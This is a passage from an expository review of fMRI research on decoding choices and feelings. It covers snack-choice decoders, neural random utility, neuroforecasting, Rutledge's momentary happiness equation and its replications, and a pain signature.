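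Earlier findings suggested that this might work. In a 2009 experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in their vmPFC and ventral striatum tracked how much they liked each one, although the task did not ask them about this.

In 2011, Ifat Levy, Glimcher and colleagues tried to predict from brain scans how 12 people would choose among 20 goods, including DVDs, stationery and lottery tickets. They first found the parts of each person's medial prefrontal cortex and striatum that responded to value during decisions about gambles. Each person then looked at every good 11 times over about an hour, and afterwards chose between every possible pair twice. The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever good had produced more activity in those areas. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the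 choice was between the goods that had produced the most and the least activity, they were right 83% of the time, but each person had only one such pair. The participants also had to decide every few trials whether to buy the good on the screen, so they may have been thinking about purchases throughout.

Smith and colleagues avoided this problem. Their volunteers, who had not eaten for four hours, looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew that they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but learned only after the scan that they would be choosing between the snacks. Of the 35 volunteers, 27 kept their heads still enough for their scans to be usable.

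The researchers divided each person's grey matter into about 45,000 small cubes, or voxels, and averaged each voxel's response to each snack. Suppose a person is choosing between crisps and chocolate. For each voxel v, the model takes the response to the crisps minus the response to the chocolate, D_v. It multiplies each difference by a weight b_v, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

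s = b₀ + Σ b_v·D_v

P(crisps) = e^s / (1 + e^s)

With two voxels, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, differences of 1.5 and 0.4, and b₀ = 0, the sum s is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The model then gives the crisps a 73% chance of being chosen.

Fitting the model means finding weights that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. With 45,000 weights and only 48 choices to learn from, countless sets of weights fit perfectly, and most of them would be useless for new choices. The researchers therefore used the LASSO, a method that penalises large weights. It maximises

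(1/T) · Σ log P(choice made) − λ · Σ |b_v|,

where T is the number of choices and λ sets the size of the penalty. A voxel keeps a weight above or below zero only if it improves the fit by more than it costs. Before this step, the researchers discarded the 99% of voxels that distinguished least between chosen and rejected snacks. The LASSO then kept about 21 voxels on average. To set λ, they hid a fifth of the training choices at a time and looked for the value that best predicted them.

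To test the model, the researchers held back two of a person's 50 choices, did every step of the fitting on the other 48, and predicted the two. They repeated this until they had predicted all 50. Each snack appeared in only one pair, so every prediction was about two snacks that were not in the data used to fit the model.

The researchers had adopted this rule after a mistake. For the first ten volunteers, the same snacks recurred in different pairs, and accuracy was well above 80%, which the researchers found implausibly high. Among 45,000 voxels, some will by chance respond strongly to only one snack, so their activity identifies that snack. If a person has chosen crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, a model can use these voxels to recognise the snacks and predict crisps over raisins without any information about value from the brain. The tests on individuals therefore used only the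 other 17 people.

The researchers also fitted models to average ratings, and predicted whether the average for a new snack would be above or below the median. Guessing would be right half the time in every row:

| Data used for fitting | What the model predicted | Correct | Average probability the model gave its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices | The same person's choices between new snacks | 61.3% | 72.7% |
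| Average ratings of 27 people | The same people's average ratings of new snacks | 73% | 79% |
| Average ratings of 14 people | Average ratings of new snacks by 13 other people | 60.3% | 79.7% |

The models were overconfident, especially about new people. A model that gives its predictions a 79.7% chance of being right but is right 60.3% of the time detects a real tendency, but its probabilities are too high to take literally.

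Individual accuracy ranged from 44% to 76%. It was significantly better than guessing for 9 of the 17 people, who averaged 68%. Smith and colleagues conclude that the method works for about half of people and fails for the rest, but they could not explain the difference by attentiveness, strength of preference or head movement. Chance could have produced most of the spread in accuracy even if the method worked equally well for everyone, because someone whose true rate is 61% will usually score between about 48% and 75% on 50 choices.

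Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the vmPFC and ventral striatum. They suggest that voxels reflecting attention or arousal help because both also vary with value. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, using regions that included one involved in visual processing. Such a decoder may work well for packages that differ in appearance but fail when the same foods come in plain boxes.

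### How a noisy signal becomes a probability

Ryan Webb, working with the researchers who ran the 2011 experiment, returned to its data to find out why the predictions had been so weak. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, adapted a standard economic model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, but utility varies randomly from moment to moment. In their version, the neural value of good i fluctuates around an average V_i, and the process that compares goods adds noise of its own. The person chooses i over j if i's total is higher at that moment. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), this happens with probability

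P(i over j) = Φ((V_i − V_j)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of all the noise in the comparison, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. If the gap between the two values equals σ, the person chooses the better good 84% of the time. If it is twice σ, the figure is 98%.

This model uses the size of the difference in neural activity between two goods, as on a cardinal scale, whereas the original analysis used only their ranking. The data support this change, since the larger the difference, the less often people changed their minds when they saw the same pair again. The scale still does not allow comparisons between people, because the link between neural activity and blood flow is stronger in some people than in others. A mango could produce twice the BOLD signal in Ana that it does in Ben even if she doesn't want it more.

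The scanner adds error to the measured values, which makes their effect on choice look smaller than it is. Webb and colleagues could estimate this error because people chose from each pair twice. All the scans came before the choices, so any error in the measured difference in value between two goods was the same both times, while the noise in choosing varied. People reversed their choice in only 9.3% of pairs, yet brain activity predicted their choices poorly. Under their model, this is because the measurement error had a standard deviation about 4.7 times that of the noise in choosing.

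With an error of that size, even a strong signal predicts choices only slightly better than chance. Suppose the measured gap between two goods is σ. If the measurement were perfect, the person would choose the better one 84% of the time. The error increases the total spread from σ to √(1 + 4.7²)σ, or about 4.8σ, so the probability falls to Φ(1/4.8), or about 58%.

The researchers regard their estimate of the error as an upper bound, because they had to simplify how the errors for different pairs are related. The estimate also includes error that a better scanner would not remove. If the chosen regions do not reflect everything a person cares about in a DVD, the model counts the missing part as measurement error.

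Five of the goods were lottery tickets, each with a 50% chance of paying a prize of between $10 and $30. The tickets with larger prizes were obviously better, and people did choose them over the $10 ticket. The model without a correction for error predicted from medial prefrontal activity that demand would rise by only 2% for the larger prizes. With the correction, it predicted a rise of about 10%, or about 20% using activity in the striatum, still far less than anyone would expect from looking at the prizes.

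### Scanning people or asking them

After making their choices, the volunteers in the snack experiment rated every snack from −3 to 3. They had chosen the snack they rated higher 85% of the time in one version of the task and 90% in the other. These figures may overstate how well ratings predict choices, because people may have adjusted their ratings to match the choices they had just made. Still, 85% is much better than the 61% achieved with scans, and a rating takes only a few seconds and doesn't require a scanner. Smith and colleagues did not test whether adding scans to ratings would have improved the predictions.

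Webb and colleagues compared how well participants' choices were matched by brain activity and by two public facts about each item, its price and its average star rating on Amazon. Brain activity alone matched 58–60% of choices, depending on the method, while price and stars together matched about 65%. All three matched about 70%, so the scans added about five percentage points to price and other shoppers' ratings. These figures are for choices used in fitting the model, but the researchers report that the results held when they fitted it to half the data and tested it on the rest. The comparison did not include the participants' own opinions of the items, so it is unknown whether the scans would have added anything to those.

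The main argument for scanning is that people's answers can be wrong in predictable ways. Smith and colleagues review evidence that people overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, and favour options that seem virtuous. A scan much less accurate than a questionnaire could still correct such errors if its own errors were different. To show that it does, researchers would need to test whether answers and scans together predict new choices better than answers alone.

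The 2007 shopping experiment came close to this test. Knutson and colleagues reported that brain activity helped predict purchases even when the model already included what people said about the products. But those scans came from the moments before a purchase, when the decision may already have been forming. Smith and colleagues also suggest cheaper measures, such as pupil size, response times and small facial movements, which might correct people's answers just as well. A scan might be useful even at 60% accuracy for someone who cannot answer questions, but all the participants in these experiments were able to answer them.

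### Forecasting what crowds will choose

Scans have compared more favourably with questionnaires when used to forecast the behaviour of a large population. Emily Falk and colleagues (2012) showed smokers three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. The campaigns that produced more activity in the smokers' medial prefrontal cortex also produced larger increases in calls to the line, while the smokers' own predictions ranked the campaigns incorrectly. With only three campaigns, however, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being right.

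Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson (2017) ran a stronger test using crowdfunding, in which many people each contribute money to a project online. They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted each person's decisions. Weeks later, the researchers checked which projects had reached their funding goals. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted the outcome, but medial prefrontal activity and the participants' choices did not. A second experiment produced the same pattern.

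Genevsky and his co-authors suggest why brain activity could forecast the market better than the choices it helped to predict. In their account, a choice combines an early emotional response, which people largely share, with later considerations that differ from one person to another. Activity in the nucleus accumbens would mostly reflect the early response, while choices also reflect the personal considerations, which do not cancel out with only 30 people.

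In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Genevsky, Lester Tong and Knutson examined when brain activity has this advantage. A sample's choices forecast those of a larger market well only if the people in the sample resembled those in the market, while activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the market's choices either way. A marketing team that could recruit a representative sample would therefore have much less reason to use brain scans.

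Averaging across people also makes a crowd easier to predict than an individual. If the errors in different people's scans are unrelated, averaging 30 people reduces the error from 4.7 times the signal to 4.7/√30, or about 0.86, times the signal. This may partly explain why accuracy in the snack experiment rose from 61% for individuals to 73% for the group's average ratings.

Averaging people's responses removes individual tastes along with errors. If Ana loves a project that most people find dull, the average response of 30 strangers may correctly forecast that the project will fail, but it will be wrong about what Ana wants. So a brain signal can forecast a market better than the sample's own choices without being a better measure of what each person in the sample wants. Part of its advantage comes from leaving out individual differences in preference.

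## Equations for momentary happiness

A model that predicts what people choose does not show how they feel when they get it. To model feelings, researchers have mostly asked people how they feel and looked for a formula that reproduces their answers. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) introduced an equation that uses a person's most recent wins and losses to predict how happy they will say they are. Most later models of momentary happiness refit this equation or change one of its terms.

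### The equation and an example

In the original experiment, each person made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some choices involved only gains, some only losses, and some were between nothing and a gamble that could win or lose money. If a person gambled, the result appeared after six seconds. After every two or three choices, the person answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line, and the researchers converted the cursor's position to a number from 0 to 100.

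The equation for happiness after trial t is

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j)·CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j)·EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j)·RPE_j,

where each sum runs over every trial j from the first to the current one. The baseline w₀ is the person's happiness when recent events have no effect. CR_j is the certain reward, if the person took it on trial j. EV_j is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took that instead, and equals the average of its two outcomes. RPE_j is the reward prediction error, which here is simply the outcome of the gamble minus EV_j. On any trial, either CR_j is zero or the other two are. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the points of happiness that each pound adds. The researchers estimated all five numbers (the baseline, the three weights and the forgetting factor γ) separately for each person, by finding the values that brought the equation closest to that person's ratings.

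An event's influence on happiness is multiplied by γ with each further trial. The average γ in the first experiment was 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago has 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of its original effect. The figure is 33% for someone with a γ of 0.8 and 1% for someone with a γ of 0.4.

Suppose Ana has a baseline of 60, a γ of 0.61, and weights of 14, 6 and 15 points per pound, which are close to the averages (per euro) in a later replication. The table shows five of her trials.

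| Trial | Choice and result | CR | EV | RPE | Points at the time | Share left after trial 5 | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a certain £0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | +7 | 14% | +1.0 |
| 2 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +21 | 23% | +4.8 |
| 3 | Gambles on winning or losing £1, loses £1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −15 | 37% | −5.6 |
| 4 | Accepts a certain loss of £0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −7 | 61% | −4.3 |
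| 5 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, gets nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 | −9 | 100% | −9.0 |

The last column adds up to about −13, so the equation predicts a rating of 47, well below Ana's baseline, even though she is £1 richer than when she started. The largest remaining effect comes from the fifth trial, in which she lost no money.

The two terms for gambles are easier to interpret after a little algebra. If R is the outcome of a gamble, then

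w₂·EV + w₃·(R − EV) = w₃·R − (w₃ − w₂)·EV.

With Ana's weights this is 15R − 9EV. Receiving more money makes her happier, and having expected more makes her less happy. If w₂ and w₃ were equal, only the money would matter. Researchers therefore test whether w₃ is larger than w₂ to find out whether expectations affect happiness once the outcome is known.

Rutledge and colleagues apply this to a delayed flight. Suppose an airline warns of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, then announces a one-hour delay. The expected delay was three hours, so if Ana minds losing an hour as much as losing a pound, the net effect is 15 × (−1) − 9 × (−3) = +12 points. Bad news can leave people happier overall if they were expecting worse, though the researchers add that warning of such a long delay might harm the airline in other ways.

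### How well it fits the ratings

In the first experiment, 26 participants did the task in a scanner. They began with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but their average happiness went from 60 to 54, a change small enough to be due to chance. On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings (r² = 0.47), with large differences between people. All three weights were positive, and w₃ was larger than w₂. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going.

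To check whether the results arose because people didn't know how much they had earned, the researchers repeated the task with 22 people who could see their running total at all times. The weights followed the same pattern. In another version, 21 people saw the results of only half of their gambles. Choosing a gamble with a positive expected value made them happier even when they never learned the result. In this version, an equation with prediction errors had a median r² of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for one that used the gamble's winnings instead. Expectations improved the fit, but most of what the equation explained did not depend on them.

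The researchers then put a shorter version into a smartphone game, in which 18,420 unpaid players each made 30 choices and gave 12 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and w₃ was larger than w₂ in all but one. The pattern also appeared when they used only each player's first rating after making choices, before players had much chance to work out what the game was about.

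An r² of 0.47 measures the equation's fit to the same ratings that the researchers used to set its five numbers. When they used the weights from the scanned group to predict the ratings of people in the other experiments, the median r² was a little over 0.23. The general form of the equation applies to new people, but much of its accuracy comes from fitting it to each person.

There is also a simpler possible explanation for why earnings rose and happiness did not. *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw, Keren and colleagues, 2023) found that people's mood falls steadily while they sit in an experiment, even if they do nothing. The effect appeared in 19 groups totalling 28,482 people. After 7.3 minutes of rest, mood had fallen by 13.8%, or about 2% per minute. Growing earnings might have made the gamblers happier while boredom made them less happy by a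 similar amount.

Comparisons between people avoid this problem, as long as everyone's mood drifts down at a similar rate. In the scanner, people who earned more did not have significantly better changes in happiness, although a sample of 26 people was large enough to detect only a strong relationship. Among the 22 people who could see their totals, those who earned more did fare better, and earnings accounted for 19% of the variation in the change in happiness. Rutledge and colleagues could explain this result from the last ten trials alone, because people who had earned more had often won recently. Jangraw and colleagues found that happiness equations fit significantly better with an extra term that changes linearly with time, and several later studies include one.

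### What the scans added

Rutledge and colleagues fitted the equation to happiness ratings, and neither the equation nor the fitting used brain measurements. They used the scans separately, to ask whether any part of the brain responds to the same events in the same way.

The researchers looked first at the ventral striatum, because earlier studies had found prediction errors there. In the 24 people with usable scans, happiness ratings correlated with the BOLD signal recorded in this region beforehand, while people viewed their options and results. The signal also rose with guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors, as happiness did. A signal that rises with winnings alone can look like a prediction error, so the researchers tested the effects of winnings and expectations separately. When a result appeared, activity was higher for larger winnings and lower for larger expectations,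 as it should be for a prediction error.

Wins and losses might affect happiness by changing activity in the striatum, which would fit these findings. Rutledge and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether the link between events and happiness weakens once striatal activity is taken into account. They found no significant mediation, whether they used the region from their own data or one from earlier studies. The striatum and the ratings may therefore both respond to wins and losses without one causing the other. With 24 people and a noisy signal, the test could also have missed a real effect. The researchers suggest a third possibility, that the striatum matters for happiness only when people can learn from their prediction errors, which they could not do in this task. Experiments that raise dopamine with the drug levodopa test the causal question more directly.

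Activity in the striatum also had no relationship with people's happiness ratings in the five seconds between the question and the appearance of the rating line. Activity in the right anterior insula did rise with the rating. Other researchers have linked this region to awareness of the body and of one's own emotions, so it may be involved in noticing or reporting a feeling. However, in the studies that Bartra and colleagues pooled, the anterior insula responded to both large rewards and large penalties, so its activity alone would be a poor guide to whether someone was happy or upset.

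### An independent replication

The first independent test, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021), came from Belgium. The researchers preregistered their plan and ran the original task on 50 people, with stakes half as large. The average r² was 0.54, all three weights were positive, and w₃ was again larger than w₂. The average γ was higher, at 0.81, so a reward from five trials back kept 35% of its effect instead of 8%. In Ana's example, this would raise her final rating from 47 to 50, because the £2 she won on the second trial would still add 11 points. The researchers suggest that γ was higher because people could see their total earnings for most of the session, which may have reminded them of earlier results.

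Other results of the replication were less favourable. When the researchers estimated everyone's parameters together, a method that pulls unusual individuals towards the group average, the r² fell to 0.32. They also compared nine equations, using a score that penalises extra terms. The original equation had scored best in 2014, but this time it scored about the same as several others. Two scored slightly better, one with a separate forgetting factor for each kind of event and one that compared each result with the best possible result. The original equation was best for 26% of people, and for another 20% the best equation included only the money received, not expectations.

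Vanhasbroeck and colleagues also looked for links between the weights and personality traits such as neuroticism and extraversion. They found none, although with a sample of 50 they could easily have missed small ones.

### Winning, learning and doing something well

In the gambling task, people know the odds, so they have nothing to learn. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, studied happiness when people must learn the odds. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, which changed at random, but not its chance of winning. In one version the better car won 80% of the time throughout, and in the other the cars swapped chances of winning every 20 races.

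To do well, people had to learn each car's chance of winning. The researchers modelled this learning with a probability prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the person's estimate of the chance of winning. If someone thinks a car has an 80% chance, the error is +0.2 if it wins and −0.8 if it loses, however many points are at stake. After each race, the estimate changes by the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

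People took the points into account when they chose. In races where the less likely winner had the higher expected value because it paid more, they bet on it 61% of the time in the stable version and 76% in the changing one. But their happiness depended mainly on the race result and the chance of winning. In the stable version, an equation with probability prediction errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for one with ordinary reward prediction errors, which include the points. In the changing version, the figures were 44% and 39%. Adding the estimated chance of winning to the first equation raised the variation it explained to 58% in the stable version and 62% in the changing one.

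The size of a prize influenced what people chose but had little detectable effect on how they felt after winning it. A model of decision utility fitted to their bets would give points a large weight, while a model of happiness fitted to their ratings would give points almost none. Decision utility and experienced utility therefore differed over a few seconds, even in people with normal memories.

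Whether learning explains the result is less clear, because people may just enjoy winning a race and dislike losing one. Blain and Rutledge also tested a simpler equation that counted only recent wins and losses, with no expectations. It explained 57% of the variation in the stable version and 63% in the changing one, about as much as the best equation. In a closer comparison, the equation with expectations did better in the stable version and tied with the simpler one in the changing version.

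Researchers have added other sources of happiness to the equation. Blain and Rutledge suggested that mood ratings could show how much people value intrinsic rewards, such as finding something out, compared with money. In 2021 Benjamin Chew and colleagues, including Blain and Rutledge, tried this with a task that combined paid learning with a test of skill that did not affect pay. Success at either part made people happier. People whose happiness depended more on skill than on money also had more vmPFC activity when they succeeded at the skill test than when they won money. The team called its method a "computational hedonometer", but it relies on what people report, unlike the machine Edgeworth imagined.

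*The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that a partner's rewards also affect a person's happiness, and that unequal results lower it on average, whichever of the two gets more. How strongly a person's happiness was affected by getting more or less than the partner predicted how generously that person divided money in a separate game.

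### Why mood might persist, and which events it keeps

The equation describes how happiness changes but doesn't explain why a feeling about one event should affect how the next one feels. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood helps animals and people learn. Suppose an animal finds more fruit than usual on several trees in a row. It could update its expectations for each tree separately, but if the cause is good weather, all the trees will have more fruit. In their theory, repeated good surprises improve the animal's mood, and a good mood makes each further fruit seem better than it is. The animal's expectations then rise faster to match the better season.

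There is experimental evidence that mood changes how rewards seem. In one study, people played two games with slot machines, and between the games a wheel of fortune gave each person a gain or a loss of $7. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who won the draw were happier during the second game, and their striatum responded more strongly to rewards. They later preferred the machines from that game, while those who lost the draw preferred the machines from the first. The two games had similar odds, so these preferences reflected the mood in which people had learned about the machines. In a preference model fitted to their choices, this effect of a chance draw would have appeared as a difference in the machines' value.

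The process can also feed on itself. If a good mood makes results seem better, they produce more good surprises, which improve the mood further until expectations catch up. Results then fall short of the inflated expectations and the mood turns. Eldar and colleagues suggest that swings of this kind might contribute to bipolar disorder. Researchers can add the idea to a happiness equation by replacing each outcome with

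perceived outcome = outcome + b·(previous mood),

where a positive b means that good moods make results seem better. A negative b means that they make results seem worse by contrast.

*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) challenges a different part of the equation, the assumption that recent events matter most. In its version, a person's expectation on each trial is the average of all earlier outcomes, instead of the average of the two amounts in the current gamble. This gives early events a lasting influence. By the fifth trial, the first outcome has counted toward four of these averages, with shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, whereas the fourth outcome has counted toward only one, with a share of 1/4. The effect of prediction errors still fades with time, so recent events also keep some influence.

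The researchers compared how well the two versions predicted a person's next rating from the earlier ones. When wins and losses came at random, as in the kind of task for which Rutledge and colleagues designed their equation, the typical squared error was 0.0165 for the new version and 0.0171 for the original, an improvement of less than 4%. Outside the laboratory, luck often comes in streaks. When the researchers arranged the task to produce long streaks of good or bad luck and adjusted it to each person's reactions, the improvement was about 14%. It was similar in a separate group of adolescents, many of whom had depression. In brain scans, activity in frontal regions tracked quantities from the new version but not from the original.

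### Testing the same people twice

If the numbers in a happiness equation describe a person, they should be similar when that person is tested again. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 healthy volunteers in Paris, most of them twice, two weeks apart. Many did two of the three tasks. The lottery, which 54 people did, resembled the original gambling task. In the quiz, people answered general-knowledge questions in runs of easy and hard ones. In the third task, they solved puzzles designed so that any of three answers could be right, so the researchers could decide in advance when to tell people they had succeeded, while people believed the result depended on their answers.

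Before fitting any real ratings, the team checked whether the method could work. They chose values for each equation, used them to generate ratings for 200 imaginary people, and then analysed these ratings as if they were real. A good method should identify the equation that produced the ratings and recover the values that went into it. The method failed when the ratings came from equations that gave good and bad results different weights, because the analysis always selected a simpler equation without that difference. Members of the same team had proposed one of the equations that failed this test in 2018.

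The baseline and the weights were easy to recover. With a realistic amount of noise in the ratings, the correlation between the true and recovered values was above 0.67 for every one of them. For γ it ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, depending on the equation, and for b, the effect of mood on perceived results, it was below 0.40. The algebra shows why γ and b are hard to separate. If w is the weight of feedback, then part of today's mood carries over through γ, and another part carries over because mood changes how the next result seems. Together they multiply the previous departure from baseline by

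γ + w·b.

A large γ with a small b therefore produces nearly the same ratings as a smaller γ with a larger b. A researcher who finds that someone's moods last a long time cannot easily tell whether that person forgets slowly or whether their earlier feelings affect how they experience new events.

The analysis of real ratings left six equations, including two simple ones for comparison. Across all three tasks combined, the equation that clearly performed best included feedback and an effect of mood on perceived feedback, but no term for expectations. This contradicts the main claim of the 2014 paper. Poor measurement of expectations might explain the result in the quiz and the puzzles, where the researchers had to estimate how well people thought they had done, but it cannot explain the result in the lottery, where they could calculate the expected value exactly.

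Carrillo and colleagues say they have no robust explanation. They think the most likely one is that, between each result and the mood rating, they had people make an unrelated choice about money, effort or delay, so that people would link the two less closely. They also asked for a rating after every trial instead of every two or three. If expectations matter only when people rate their happiness straight after a result, the effect may be closer to a brief reaction than to a mood.

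Some people's ratings barely depended on the results. The researchers compared the winning equation with a straight line, in which mood only rises or falls with time. The equation did better for 70% of people in the quiz and 69% in the puzzles, but for only 54% in the lottery. They had already excluded 17 of the 54 lottery players for ratings that hardly changed, so the equation beat the line for about 20 of the remaining 37. A high r² can therefore be misleading when an equation includes a time trend, because the trend may account for much of the fit.

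The next table gives the correlations between the two sessions.

| Measure | Lottery | Quiz | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the raw mood ratings | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Baseline | not significant | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Weight of feedback | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Forgetting factor γ | not significant | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Effect of mood on perceived feedback | not significant | not significant | not significant |

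The baseline and the weight of feedback were fairly stable in most tasks, but the forgetting factor, γ, was not. Its correlation between sessions was 0.22, so a person's γ in one session accounts for about 5% of the variation in γ two weeks later. Blain and Rutledge had found a correlation of 0.41 between people's γ in two racing tasks and suggested that γ might be a stable trait, but their participants did both tasks in one visit. Real changes in people over two weeks could also lower the correlations, and the Paris team did not collect the clinical questionnaires that might have detected them. The simple average of a person's ratings, which requires no model, was at least as stable as any number from the equation.

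### Depression, anxiety and the weight of surprises

About eight weeks after the Paris study appeared, a much larger one supported the original equation. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,043 people in China, 1,142 of whom played a gambling game with mood ratings. The 2014 equation, with a straight-line trend added, explained 64% to 69% of the variation in three general-population groups and 47% in a group of 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. In all four groups, w₃ was larger than w₂.

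The two studies disagree on whether expectations have a negative weight. The equations in the Paris study had one weight for outcomes and another for expectations, and by the algebra given earlier, a negative weight on expectations is the same as w₃ being above w₂. Wang and colleagues found such an effect, but the Paris team found that a term for it did not improve the equation enough to be worth including. Sample size may be part of the reason, and so may the procedure, because the Chinese players rated their mood every two or three trials with no other task in between, as in 2014. Testing the same people with both procedures would show whether the extra choice weakens the effect of expectations.

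The main aim of the Chinese study was to separate depression from anxiety. The two usually occur together, so the researchers used questionnaires to divide each person's symptoms into a part common to both conditions, a part specific to depression and a part specific to anxiety. People with more depression-specific symptoms had a lower w₃, so surprises moved their mood less, while people with more anxiety-specific symptoms had a higher w₃. These opposite effects could cancel out if researchers don't separate the two conditions, which may be why earlier studies found normal reactions to surprises in people with depression.

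These effects are small. Among the patients, the correlation between depression-specific symptoms and w₃ was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between them. The effect of anxiety was even weaker. It was clear only when the researchers combined the three non-clinical groups, and it did not appear in the patients. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* (Wang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in another weight. The mood of 58 adolescent patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour responded less to certain rewards than that of 25 other patients and 118 healthy adolescents. Differences of this size may help researchers understand groups, but they are too small to diagnose one person.

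### From minutes to a life

All these equations describe how people feel over a few minutes while they win and lose small amounts of money, points or approval. With a γ of 0.61, an event from ten trials ago has less than 1% of its original effect. The terms are also specific to the task. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues point out that the equation assumes a choice between a certain option and a gamble, whereas in real life every option may be uncertain.

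The equation gives odd results over longer periods. Suppose Ana receives a guaranteed £0.50 on every trial. Each payment adds 7 points, and the fading effects of earlier payments add up until her happiness levels off at 7/(1 − 0.61), or about 18 points above her baseline, where it stays as long as the payments continue. People tend to get used to lasting changes, and Rutledge and colleagues suggest this could happen because people's expectations adjust over time. Their equation includes no such adjustment for guaranteed rewards, so it would need an extra term to show people getting used to even a steady income.

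Rutledge and colleagues also measured life satisfaction, asking people before each experiment, "Taken all together, how happy are you with your life these ..." The insula's response to momentary happiness was similar in people who were satisfied with their lives and people who were not. The researchers suggest that life satisfaction may reflect momentary happiness added up over a long time, much like Kahneman's total utility, but a single session of gambling cannot test this.

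In the equation, anything that lasts longer than the task can only affect the baseline, w₀. Health, friendships, work and savings may influence w₀, and in the Chinese study it was lower in people with more of the symptoms that depression and anxiety share. But researchers estimate w₀ from the same ratings the equation is meant to explain. If Ana's baseline is 60 and Ben's is 40, the equation can describe how each reacts to losing a pound, but it cannot explain why Ana is happier than Ben.

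## Brain patterns that track pleasure, pain and mood

The happiness equations predict a person's ratings from recent events. Researchers have also built decoders that use brain activity to predict how people feel. These decoders might one day help patients who cannot describe their feelings. They usually combine activity from many parts of the brain, because no known region responds to only one feeling.

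### Weights, scores and cut-offs

Like the decoder for snack choices, a whole-brain decoder of feeling multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The table shows an invented pain decoder with three voxels, applied to two scans of Ana.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | |
| Activity during painful heat | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.3 |
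| Activity during gentle warmth | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.45 − 0.6 = 0.45 |

Researchers can set a cut-off, say 1, and count any higher score as pain. Or they can compare two scans of the same person and count the one with the higher score as more painful. Both methods work for Ana. Suppose Ben's blood flow responds three times as strongly as Ana's, and he scores 3.9 for the heat and 1.35 for the warmth. The cut-off wrongly counts his warmth as pain, but the comparison still gives the right answer. Decoders therefore tend to be more accurate when used to compare scans of the same person, but such comparisons cannot show whether Ana's pain is worse than Ben's.

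Researchers find the weights from scans paired with ratings. There are far more voxels than scans, so they often first group voxels whose activity rises and falls together into fewer patterns. They fit these patterns to the ratings, usually with a LASSO penalty on large weights, and then convert the result back into one weight per voxel. To test the method, they fit the decoder to everyone but one person, predict that person's ratings, and repeat this for each person. In a stricter test, they fix the weights and apply them to a new group of people, preferably scanned on a different scanner.

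### Pain and unpleasant pictures

The best-known decoder of this kind is for pain. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, applied four levels of heat, from harmless warmth to strong pain, to the forearms of 20 people. The decoder predicted the ratings of people left out of the fitting with an average error of about one point on a nine-point scale. The researchers then fixed the decoder's weights and tested it on 94 other people in three more experiments. The table shows results from two of these.

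| Scans compared | People | First scan above cut-off | Second scan below cut-off | First scan scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth, different scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat and photo of an ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Photo of an ex-partner and photo of a friend | 40 | 27% | 88% | 56% |

The 40 people in the lower rows had recently been through a break-up and still felt rejected. Seeing a photo of their ex-partner rather than a friend upset them about as much as painful heat did compared with warmth. Yet the decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing responses to the two photos, so its score reflects something about physical pain rather than distress in general. In the group of 33, the score was also higher for intense warmth than for mild warmth, although neither hurt, so it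 does not reflect pain alone. The researchers also had to reset the cut-off for the different scanner, so scores from different machines are not directly comparable.

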